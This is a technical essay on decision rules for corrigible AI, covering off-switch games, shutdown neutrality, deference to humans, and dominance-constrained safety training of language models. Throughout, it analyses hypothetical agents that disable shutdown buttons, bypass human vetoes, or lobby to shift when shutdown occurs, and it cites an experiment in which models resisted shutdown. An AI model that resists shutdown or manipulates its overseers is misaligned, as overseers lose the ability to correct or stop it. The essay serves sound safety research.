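Thorstad objects that neutral agents reason like a tax-dodger who argues that he will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases he will be richer if he doesn't pay. The dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Reasoning case by case is sound only when the choice doesn't affect which case arises, and resisting shutdown is meant to affect whether shutdown happens.

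The loss in performance can be large. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an agent that always takes the long run collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the long run's coin is worth 100 instead, the first agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. Both agents have a usefulness of 1, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

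The gridworlds exaggerate one part of this loss. Outside them, almost every action leaves some chance of each shutdown time, so an agent that takes those chances as fixed would not need to choose between lengths at random. It would also still protect itself from accidents, because only a press of the button counts as shutdown. Thornley's agent waits for a gap in the traffic instead of risking an accident that would end its work. But it would not sacrifice anything to delay a shutdown, however much future value the delay would bring. If the late draft of the mayor's speech were worth 1,000 points instead of 9, and influencing shutdown still used up one point, the agent would give up about 298 expected points by leaving the probabilities alone. An agent that sacrificed points to delay shutdown would have the incentive to resist that the proposal aims to remove, so designers can't eliminate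 this loss without giving up the protection. They can reduce it by letting humans decide when the agent should have more time.

Thorstad doubts that the protection is necessary in the cases that matter most, where an agent is about to cause a catastrophe. The theorem about preventing a button press covers an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but may prefer to drop it once its owner says so. An agent asked to shut down also learns that humans expect something to go wrong. If it cares about human wishes, it would therefore not be indifferent to having tampered with the button after such a request, which contradicts the theorem's sixth assumption.

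This point matters especially for an agent that complies by default. Suppose it ranks a disaster below an unfinished task and an unfinished task below a finished one. After the request, it thinks that resisting carries a 1% chance of disaster, a 4% chance of an unfinished task and a 95% chance of a finished one. Complying still offers an even chance of finishing, with no chance of disaster. Resisting no longer dominates, so the agent complies. An expected value maximiser with the same beliefs would comply only if it considered the gap in value between a disaster and an unfinished task to be at least 45 times the gap between an unfinished task and a finished one.

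The argument works only if the agent ranks disasters roughly as humans do and believes the warning. But Thornley designed the proposal for agents that may have learned the wrong goals despite their developers' efforts. If an agent ranks outcomes only by whether its task gets finished, an urgent request to stop is evidence that someone is about to press the shutdown button, which makes disabling the button more valuable to the agent.

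## Deferring to a human whose values conflict

An agent whose only goal is to serve a human has less reason to disable the button, because it can learn something about what the human wants from a request to stop. Researchers study such agents in assistance games, in which a human and a robot pursue the same values but only the human knows what they are, so the robot has to learn them from her behaviour. Researchers can also use these games to formally study the asking rule, under which an agent hands over choices that dominance doesn't settle.

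### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to the human.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. A rational human who knows the plan's value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot gains because her decision gives it information. If the robot were already certain that the plan was worth 10, waiting would have the same expected value as acting at once.

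But if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 37.5%. A robot that is certain the plan is good will bypass her if there is any chance that she would wrongly stop it. Bypassing a human is not always bad. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

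*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice still depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an uncertain agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn our actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a robot with another source of information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what the human wants, and only then decide.

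These results use expected value, but dominance leads to the same choice when the human is rational. Waiting yields 10 if the plan is good and 0 if it is bad. In both cases it is at least as good as acting and as switching off, so it statewise dominates both. If there is any chance of human error, waiting dominates neither, because it carries some risk of −6, which switching off does not, and has a smaller chance of 10 than acting does. A permissive agent could then choose any of the three.

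### Several values at once

Benavoli and colleagues extend the game to a human with several values and no fixed rate of exchange between them. She first sends the robot a set of her choices, from which it estimates a utility function for each value. The robot then compares a new act with the status quo and can carry out the act, keep the status quo or defer to her. Each option has one score per value. One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one.

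The robot averages over its uncertainty within each value, so this is not stochastic dominance. It needs magnitudes within each value, but doesn't need to know how much one value counts against another. Those magnitudes are hard to learn from choices. Benavoli and colleagues point out that error-free choices reveal only how a utility function orders the options, so the averages partly reflect the robot's initial assumptions.

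To adapt their example, suppose a retailer's employee cares about customers' goodwill and the company's money. A customer reports a faulty product, and the robot proposes an immediate refund. The status quo is to ask for the product back, which scores (0, 0) on goodwill and money. The refund scores (3, −1), so neither option dominates the other. In the model, the human herself follows a default-keeping rule, since she keeps the status quo unless the new act dominates it.

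Benavoli and colleagues call a human error-prone when random noise affects how she scores the options, and a robot certain when it has no doubt about her utility functions. They state these results:

| | One value | Several values |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human, certain robot | Deferring equals the best alternative | Nothing dominates deferring |
| Error-prone human, certain robot | Deferring is never optimal | Another option always dominates deferring |
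| Rational human, uncertain robot | Deferring is always optimal | Nothing dominates deferring |
| Error-prone human, uncertain robot | It depends | It depends |

With one value, a formula settles the last row. Let m be the robot's estimate of how much better the act is than the status quo, q the standard deviation of that estimate, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in her score for each option. On average, deferring improves on the status quo by

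m × Φ(m/s) + (q²/s) × φ(m/s), where s = √(q² + 2σ²).

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution and φ is its density. When m is positive, the first term is less than m because she may stop a good action. The second term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it is zero when q is 0. If m and σ are both 1, a robot with q = 0 expects 0.76 from deferring and 1 from acting, so it acts. With the same m and σ, a robot defers only if q is above about 1.3.

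The results for several values are less secure. Benavoli and colleagues say the results hold specifically when one action is strictly better than another, so they don't cover the refund. Suppose the robot is certain of the refund's scores and the human is error-prone. If she approves the refund by mistake with probability p, deferring averages (3p, −p). With a noise level of 1 on each score, p is about 0.24 and the average is (0.71, −0.24). That is better than the status quo for goodwill and better than the refund for money, so neither dominates deferring. Benavoli and colleagues also allow a different test that keeps only options that are best on at least one value. This test excludes deferring but permits both the refund and the status quo.

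Conflicting values can also give an uncertain robot a reason to bypass a rational human. Suppose an act is equally likely to score (3, −1) or (−1, 3) on two values. The human would refuse in both cases, so deferring yields (0, 0). Acting yields (1, 1) on average, which dominates deferring, so the robot would act even though it was certain she would say no. The proof that a robot would never do this treats each value separately, as though deferring always secured the better score on both.

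Less extreme numbers give the same result. Suppose the robot expects the act to improve each value by 1, with independent, normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 1. Acting then improves each value by 1 on average, while deferring to a rational human improves each by 0.91 if she has two values and 0.54 if she has five. The more values she has, the more likely it is that at least one of them suffers and she refuses. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often when there are several values, because several are harder to estimate than one, but her greater reluctance to approve anything also makes deferring less worthwhile.

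Stochastic dominance avoids this problem because it compares whole results instead of averages. Suppose the robot knows the scores of the status quo. Deferring to a rational human then guarantees a result at least as good as the status quo. Acting risks a worse result unless the act is certain to be at least as good as the status quo, in which case deferring leads to an equally good result. Acting therefore never stochastically dominates deferring to a rational human, even when her values conflict.

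### Making the robot ask

A robot may still decline to defer when no other option dominates deferring, because other options may be undominated too. If the employee is rational and the robot is certain of her values, the refund, the status quo and deferring are all undominated. Benavoli and colleagues describe the robot as undecided in such cases and say that it takes no action, but that is an additional rule. Under the permissive rule, the robot may issue the refund without asking.

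Designers could make the robot ask by making deferring its default, so that it acts alone only when acting stochastically dominates deferring. This offers some protection even if the human makes mistakes. An act is bad here if it is worse than the status quo on at least one value. If the robot acts alone, a bad act always has a bad result, but if it defers, the result is bad only if the human approves the act. Acting can therefore dominate deferring only if the robot is certain that the act isn't bad, or certain that she would approve it if it were. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the act is bad is enough to make the robot ask, as long as she might reject a bad act.

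The protection depends on the robot never rounding such chances down to zero. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) illustrated the danger with a simulation in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, which they repeated in a later paper. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and calculated what robots that estimated the function in different ways would do. A robot that used a single best estimate never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the full range of possible functions sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

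The first result follows from the theory, since the human made mistakes and the robot had no uncertainty. The simulation used only one utility function, so it did not test conflicting values. But it does show that rough estimates of uncertainty can be enough to make a robot defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't estimate human values with models that give only point predictions, such as ordinary neural networks.

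Questions also take up people's time. If the robot treats that time as a penalty and is certain of the human's values, it never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who want to keep control not to penalise the robot for asking. This would preserve its incentive to ask, but it wouldn't give an overloaded supervisor more time to answer.

### Forced choices in preference data

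Developers train reward models on comparisons that can make people seem less reliable than they are, because people have to pick one answer even when each is better in a different respect. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person in this position weighs their values against each other, with weights that vary from one occasion to the next.

Suppose the employee has to choose between the refund and the status quo. If goodwill has weight w and money has weight 1 − w, she chooses the refund when 3w − (1 − w) > 0, which means that w is above 0.25. In general, if w has mean t and standard deviation τ, she chooses the new act with a probability of about

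Φ( [t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] ÷ [τ × |d₁ − d₂|] ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the act's advantages on the two values. If t is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, she chooses the refund 69% of the time. If the refund were better on both values, she would choose it every time.

A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret the other 31% of her choices as mistakes. A Bradley–Terry reward model would record a gap of 0.8 in favour of the refund and would not show that her values conflict. The results for one value show that a robot that is certain of its estimates never defers to someone who makes mistakes. Such a robot can therefore bypass her even though she is perfectly rational.

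Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they can't compare the options. In a demonstration with 100 artificial choices, their method recovered two utility functions from such answers. But a person may also be unable to choose because the options are too similar to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this case separately, with a small penalty for failing to decide, and find that one robot they consider should not defer. Developers would therefore need to know why someone declined to choose. They could improve one option slightly and ask again, since this would usually let the person choose only if the options were nearly tied.

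### Giving the shutdown command priority

An order to shut down is a special case, because designers may want the robot to obey it however valuable its task is. Benavoli and colleagues start by assuming that the value of being on or off doesn't depend on the task, so the robot can score the two separately and add the scores. A fixed score for being off then doesn't work. If it outweighs every task, the robot will switch itself off unasked. If it doesn't, some task may be valuable enough for the robot to resist shutdown. This problem agrees with Thornley's theorems about useful agents. The score therefore has to depend on the instruction, so that the robot gets a bonus for obeying.

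Any finite bonus for obeying the command can be too small. If each task is worth up to 10, six tasks can outweigh a bonus of 50. With an infinite bonus, the robot couldn't tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the command lexical priority. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the command and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts by the second letter only when the first letters match.

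They recommend building this priority into the robot because it is hard to learn from examples. If the examples don't record which instruction the human gave, the robot learns only whether people usually prefer it on or off. Language models may not give official instructions priority either. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it appeared in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence over users' messages.

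Lexical priority can keep a robot from doing ordinary tasks when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts not killing anyone above everything else. It can't drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They argue that shutdown is easier to handle, because the command is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

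But the robot's compliance may be uncertain. Suppose one method gives it a 99.99% chance of receiving and obeying a shutdown command, and another raises this to 99.991% but takes twice as long. If the robot ranks options first by their chance of compliance, it must choose the slower method. It might spend nearly all its time checking that its receiver works. Designers could tell it to ignore small differences, but they would then have to decide how much compliance to give up for the sake of the task.

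The robot may also try to influence whether anyone gives the command. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol car production. The agent always responds correctly to the button, but it also diverts some of its capacity to lobbying over when the button is pressed. It lobbies for a later press if electric cars are worth 1.5 each after the press, and for an earlier one if they are worth 2.5. In these runs, it did no lobbying only when they were worth exactly 2.

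Lexical priority doesn't remove this incentive. A robot that would obey either instruction gets the same obedience score for both, so it has a reason to steer people towards the one that is better for its task. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model decisions over time, in which an agent may accept a worse result now to manipulate the button later. Holtman addresses the problem by having the agent calculate the necessary compensation when people press the button, so designers don't have to set the exact value in advance.

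### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The case for deferring also assumes that the human knows enough to judge the robot's proposal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept a rational human and a robot that shares her goals. In their example, she wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version its code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

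| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the robot always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. They do better if the robot runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

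Deferring by default doesn't prevent this. When the robot has code for 1.0, she refuses it if the computer runs 1.0 and approves it if the computer runs 2.0, where it doesn't work. Asking therefore leads to 0 and −1 respectively. Running the code without asking leads to 3 and −1, so it dominates asking. Doing nothing also dominates asking. A robot that asks whenever neither of those options dominates the other would choose the worst of the three.

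The robot could solve the problem by telling her which version the code is for. She would then approve only code that works, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot can communicate everything it has observed, there is always an optimal strategy in which it defers every time. Partial improvements in what the human sees or what the robot can communicate can make the robot defer less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks when the human sees only the first digit, but runs one type of code without asking when she sees the full number. In other cases, adding a single message to the robot's vocabulary can change it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

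Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief between the human and the robot undermine their guarantees too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. One part of the proposal penalises actions that affect a broad range of other objectives. In the file example, a robot designed to value deference for its own sake would keep asking even if it couldn't explain what the code was for, and the human would get an average of 1 instead of 1.75.

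## Training language models to meet a dominance constraint

In the cases so far, the agent itself compared its options. Developers can also make the comparison while training a language model, which then needs no concept of dominance. They score the harm in the model's answers and require the scores to dominate those of an earlier model.

### Limits on average harm

The usual approach limits average harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Both learn from people's comparisons of answers. The cost model also learns from labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe, so an answer with a cost of 0 or less counts as safe. The language model then learns to

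maximise average reward − β × drift from the reference model, subject to average cost ≤ τ.

The reference model is the language model before this stage of training, β sets the penalty for differing from it, and τ is the limit on cost. *Safe RLHF* starts with a constraint on the cost of every answer but replaces it with a constraint on the average cost, because it is hard to guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

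A limit on the average harm score can permit rare disasters. If 99% of a model's answers score −2 and 1% score 100, the average is −0.98, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) points out that the best policy under such a limit may occasionally cause catastrophes and be overcautious the rest of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical check that the limit holds, but the limit is still on the average.

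### Dominance as a constraint

The alternative comes from operations research. In *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (2004), Dentcheva and Ruszczyński studied how to find the best option among those that dominate a benchmark, such as the portfolio with the highest expected return among those that dominate a stock index. They began with second-order dominance and extended the theory to first-order dominance in *Optimization Under First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2004).

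First-order constraints are harder to work with than second-order ones because a blend of two acceptable options may be unacceptable. Suppose the benchmark is an even gamble between $0 and $2. One asset pays $2 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and another does the reverse, so each has the same odds as the benchmark. An investor who puts half their money in each gets $1 for certain. This blend fails the first-order test because it has no chance of paying $2, though it passes the second-order test.

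Optimisers often replace a constraint with a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight until the constraint holds. A limit on average cost needs only one weight. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński showed that the weights for a dominance constraint form a utility function, which for first-order dominance is an increasing step function. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) describes the constraint as protection against the least favourable utility function in a class.

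Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Expectations* that dominance can't serve as a general goal for machine learning because it leaves many pairs of options unranked. As a constraint, it only has to compare each candidate with one benchmark. Developers who use it this way are again applying the default-keeping rule, with the benchmark as the default.

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, applied first-order dominance to language model training. For each answer that people had approved or rejected, they measured how much more likely the trained model was than the reference model to give it. They then trained the model so that the values for approved answers would dominate those for rejected ones. To measure violations, they sorted both lists, paired their values in order from lowest to highest, and penalised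 pairs in which the rejected answer had the higher value. They did not apply this constraint to harm scores.

### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which applies stochastic dominance only to harm and still maximises average reward. RAD keeps the reward model, the cost model and the drift penalty, but replaces the limit on average cost with a dominance comparison between the trained model's costs and the reference model's.

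Comparing the trained model with the reference model involves sampling answers from both, scoring them with the cost model and computing the quantiles of each model's scores. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the cost that 90% of answers do not exceed. Let R(q) be the reference model's cost at quantile q and T(q) the trained model's. Lower costs are better, so the trained model dominates if T(q) is never above R(q) and is below it for some q.

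A yes-or-no test would give training nothing to improve gradually. RAD instead adds up the gaps in the trained model's favour:

gain = ∫ max(R(q) − T(q), 0) dq, for q from 0 to 1.

The constraint requires the gain to be at least κ, a number the developers choose. Suppose four reference answers have costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four answers from the trained model have costs of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The gaps between them, taken in order, are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the gain is their average, 1.5.

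The gain is also the solution to an optimal-transport problem, in which one distribution is turned into another with the lowest total penalty. Matching a trained answer of cost x with a reference answer of cost y adds a penalty of max(y − x, 0), and pairing the sorted lists gives the lowest total. But the best matching can change abruptly when the scores change slightly, which makes it hard to tell how to adjust the model. Chittepu and colleagues therefore add a small term that favours spreading each answer over several partners. Sinkhorn iteration, a standard procedure, solves this smoothed problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix.

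During training, each answer earns its reward plus a bonus for every quantile of the trained model's costs that the answer's own cost does not exceed. The bonus for a quantile depends on how much the gain would grow if that quantile fell. Training raises the weight on these bonuses while the gain is below κ and lowers it when the gain is above κ.

### Giving more weight to the worst answers

RAD can also count some quantiles more than others, by multiplying each gap by a weight w(q). This connects it to spectral risk measures, which economists use to summarise a distribution of losses in one number:

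risk = ∫ w(q) × Q(q) dq.

Here Q(q) is the cost at quantile q. The weights w(q) add up to 1 and never fall as q rises, so worse results count at least as much as better ones. Equal weights give the average cost. Another common choice, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst results, such as the highest 10% of costs. A linear weighting, w(q) = 2q, lies between the two.

Let the loss be the total of the gaps that go against the trained model, ∫ w(q) × max(T(q) − R(q), 0) dq, and weight the gain in the same way. Chittepu and colleagues prove that

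risk of the reference model − risk of the trained model = gain − loss.

If the trained model dominates, the loss is zero for any choice of weights, so none of these measures of risk can rise. If the gain is also at least κ, the risk falls by at least κ.

Both the gain and the risk depend on the sizes of the costs. Doubling every cost would double the gain without changing which model dominates, so the sizes of the costs the cost model assigns matter again, as do any errors in its ranking of answers.

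### Results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the Alpaca instruction dataset to make the reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They set κ to 10 for RAD and τ to −10 for Safe RLHF, since the reference model's average cost was about 0. They tried seven weightings, with three training runs each.

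The cost model judged whether answers to BeaverTails test prompts were safe, and the reward model judged how helpful they were. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models' answers was less harmful. The last two columns compare each version with Safe RLHF, leaving out ties:

| RAD weighting | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | Less harmful, HarmBench | More harmful, HarmBench |
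|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | Similar | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around the 90% quantile (VaR) | 88% | Lower | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | Lower | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | Lower | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | Similar | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | Similar | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | Similar | 28.0% | 19.9% |

On BeaverTails, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, compared with 55% of the reference model's. Five of the seven versions of RAD beat Safe RLHF, while the uniform and VaR versions did slightly worse on average and varied more between runs. The power and exponential weightings, which emphasise the worst answers without ignoring the rest, had the best overall record, as they were safer than Safe RLHF on both tests and about as helpful. All seven versions easily beat the reference model on HarmBench and were more helpful than it.

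The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but its worst 10% of answers were less costly, as expected from its weighting. The uniform version, which is the closest to plain dominance, did no better than a limit on average cost, so the benefit seems to come from the extra weight on bad answers.

Even that is uncertain, because the two methods also use different training algorithms. RAD uses REINFORCE, which scores whole answers, while Safe RLHF uses PPO, which trains an additional network to predict costs and rewards. A fairer test would train both with the same algorithm and add a version that limits CVaR directly.

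### Why the constraint does not guarantee dominance

Dominance requires the loss to be zero, but RAD's constraint requires only that the gain be large. Let the reference answers again cost 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let the trained model's answers cost 0, 0, 0 and 10. The gaps in its favour are 1, 2, 3 and 0, so the gain is 1.5, exactly as it was for the model whose answers cost 0, 1, 1 and 2. But the worst answer now costs 10 instead of 4, so the trained model does not dominate. Different weightings give:

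| Weighting | Reference risk | Trained risk | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Linear | 3.125 | 4.375 | 1.375 | 2.625 |
| Worst quarter only | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

With uniform weights and κ at 1.5, the model passes even though its average cost has not fallen. If the last answer cost 1,000 instead of 10, the gain would still be 1.5, so the model would still pass, but its average cost would be 250 and a limit on average cost would reject it. The uniform constraint is never stricter than the matching limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the gain minus the loss, so any model that lowers the average by κ must have a gain of at least κ.

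Weighting only the worst answers catches this example, but not every similar one. Suppose the costliest 10% of answers all cost 20 under the reference model. Under the trained model, nine-tenths of the costliest 10% cost 5 and the rest cost 1,000. The gain is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which meets RAD's requirement of 10, even though the average cost of these answers rises from 20 to 104.5.

The bonuses have the same flaw. In the example with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 10, an answer that costs 0 earns bonuses for three quantiles, but an answer that costs 5, 10 or 1,000 earns none. Training still favours the harmless answer, but it gives the model no more reason to avoid a catastrophic answer than a moderately harmful one.

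Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large gain does not prove dominance, and their guarantee of lower risk assumes that the loss falls to zero. They report that the loss typically approaches zero near the end of training. But their results give only the gain minus the loss, which can be positive even when the worst answers get worse. The obvious fix is to limit the loss as well, which is closer to what Melnyk and colleagues did when they penalised violations.

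Even then, developers would have to estimate the loss from a sample. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none. Dominance over a poor reference model is also a weak guarantee. Almost half of this reference model's answers were unsafe, so a model could dominate it and still be unsafe much of the time.

### Harm that pooling hides

RAD combines the costs from all prompts into one distribution, so a model can dominate the reference model overall and still become more harmful on a particular prompt. For example, the reference model's answers might have a cost of 1 on a medical question and 5 on a question about weapons, while the trained model's answers have costs of 4 and 1. The pooled costs fall from 1 and 5 to 1 and 4, so the trained model dominates even though its answer to the medical question is much more harmful.

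Limits on the average cost have a similar problem, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls safety compensation. A very safe answer with a cost of −10 can offset an unsafe one with a cost of 5, because their average is −2.5. In one experiment, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer. The paper's own method counts only the harmful part of each cost, max(cost, 0), so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. This method reduced the number of unsafe answers.

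Developers could instead require dominance on every prompt. They would then need to sample enough answers to each prompt to estimate a distribution, whereas RAD samples two per prompt.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy with the best average outcome may leave some individuals worse off than the status quo. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) requires the new policy to dominate the old one for every user, using only the users' rankings of outputs. The method moves probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high. Each shift therefore leaves every user at least as well off, under any scores that fit the rankings.

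They tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal. Two simulated users both preferred short routes, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain areas. To measure dominance, they took 100 routes from the new policy and 100 from the old one, and counted how many they could pair so that the user preferred the new route in each pair. This is the rearrangement test for dominance applied to samples. They compared their method with a reward model that combined both users' true rewards and with a method based on pairwise preferences:

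| Method | Change in reward, user 1 | Change in reward, user 2 | Pairs won, user 1 | Pairs won, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Pairwise preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 | 100% | 41.0% |
| Dominance for every user | +0.62 | +0.44 | 100% | 98.8% |

Rewards are measured in standard deviations of the old policy's reward. Only the dominance method helped both users, though the pairwise method improved an equal mixture of their rewards more. Of the training methods described here, the dominance method is the most faithful to dominance, because it never uses the sizes of the rewards. With more users, it would probably change the policy less, since one user's objection is enough to block a shift.

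### Other ways to limit rare harms

Some methods control bad outcomes without requiring dominance. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Beyond Expectations*, let developers ask for improvements at particular quantiles of a language model's scores. This is easier than improving every quantile, but scores at the other quantiles can get worse.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires penalise only the part of the cost that exceeds a budget. In a simulated driving task, an agent with a limit on average cost kept its average just under the budget, but its individual costs often exceeded the budget and were sometimes more than double it. The agent with the new penalty had almost no expected excess and earned only slightly less reward. Their method also beat every rival method in all 16 navigation tasks they tried. Developers can change the budget after training. Requiring a lower expected excess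 than the reference for every possible budget, not just one, would be equivalent to requiring second-order dominance.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of RAD's four authors, returns to average cost for a different purpose. Its method leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among the model's answers by the score reward − λ × cost. Because the constraint is on average cost, the method needs only a single number, λ, which a binary search on a small set of prompts can find. A full dominance constraint would need a different penalty function in place of λ × cost, and finding a whole function is much harder.

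### Testing whether an agent uses dominance

A model trained under any of these constraints does not necessarily compare its own options by dominance. The developers compare two models' answers over many prompts, and the model may meet the constraint just by refusing dangerous requests. If it later manages a company's server, it could still choose the option with the highest expected score, or disable a shutdown button to finish its work. Conversely, an agent that follows the default-keeping rule perfectly could fail a harm constraint because its default is harmful.

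To find out which rule an agent follows, researchers would need choices on which the rules disagree. The earlier server example provides some. The default is to leave the software alone, with a 10% chance that the server is down, 60% that it is slow and 30% that it is fast. "Down" scores 0 and "slow" scores 1:

| Alternative (down, slow, fast) | Score for "fast" | Expected value maximiser | Default-keeping agent |
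|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (10%, 40%, 50%) | 10 | Installs it | Installs it |
| Riskier patch (11%, 39%, 50%) | 10 | Installs it | Keeps the default |
| Rewrite (20%, 0%, 80%) | 10 | Rewrites | Keeps the default |
| Rewrite (20%, 0%, 80%) | 1.1 | Keeps the default | Keeps the default |

The small patch doesn't distinguish the two agents, because both install it. The two rewrites are more informative because only the score for "fast" differs between them and the ranking stays the same, so an agent that uses only the ranking should choose the same way both times. An agent that avoids all drastic changes would also keep the default in the last three rows. The test should therefore include drastic changes that do dominate, such as a rewrite with a 10% chance of an outage and a 90% chance of a fast server, which a default-keeping agent has to accept.

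Researchers would also have to establish how the agent ranks the outcomes and what probabilities it assigns to them, since an apparent violation might reflect a different ranking. They would need to repeat each choice, because language models often answer the same question differently. And they would need tasks that, unlike the prompts that tested timestep dominance, don't state the probabilities and scores, because an agent might follow the rule only when it is given those numbers.

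## Exploitation across a series of choices

Tests of this kind apply to one choice at a time. An agent could pass them all and still do badly, because a series of individually undominated choices can produce a dominated result. A money pump is a series of trades that exploits this weakness. The agent accepts each trade willingly but ends up with something worse than it started with.

### Trading in a circle

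Suppose an agent holds a ticket that will pay $1 or $11 on the toss of a fair coin. A trader offers $5 for it, and then offers a poorer ticket for the $5:

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Improved ticket | $1 | $11 |
| Cash | $5 | $5 |
| Plain ticket | $0 | $10 |

The cash is more likely than either ticket to be worth at least $5, and either ticket is more likely than the cash to be worth at least $10. Dominance therefore doesn't rank the cash against either ticket, so a permissive agent may accept both swaps. It then holds the plain ticket, which pays a dollar less than the improved one however the coin lands. The agent's ranking of prospects is incomplete, although it can rank any two sums of money. An expected value maximiser would refuse the first swap, because the improved ticket is worth $6 on average, which is more than the cash.

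A default-keeping agent whose default is whatever it currently holds would also refuse. No series of trades can return it to the holding it started with, because dominance is transitive. If each new holding dominates the one before, the last dominates the first.

It can lose out when the trades run in the opposite direction. Suppose it holds the plain ticket and can swap it for $5, then swap the $5 for the improved ticket. It refuses the $5, so it never gets the improved ticket and misses a free dollar. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate this with two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy below both and the other ranks it above both. If they have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by switching to anchovy first, they stay with mushroom.

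Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory as a requirement of rationality. Many writers on AI safety go further and predict that capable agents will become expected utility maximisers, since otherwise they would be open to exploitation. If they are right, an agent that starts out choosing by stochastic dominance might not continue to do so.

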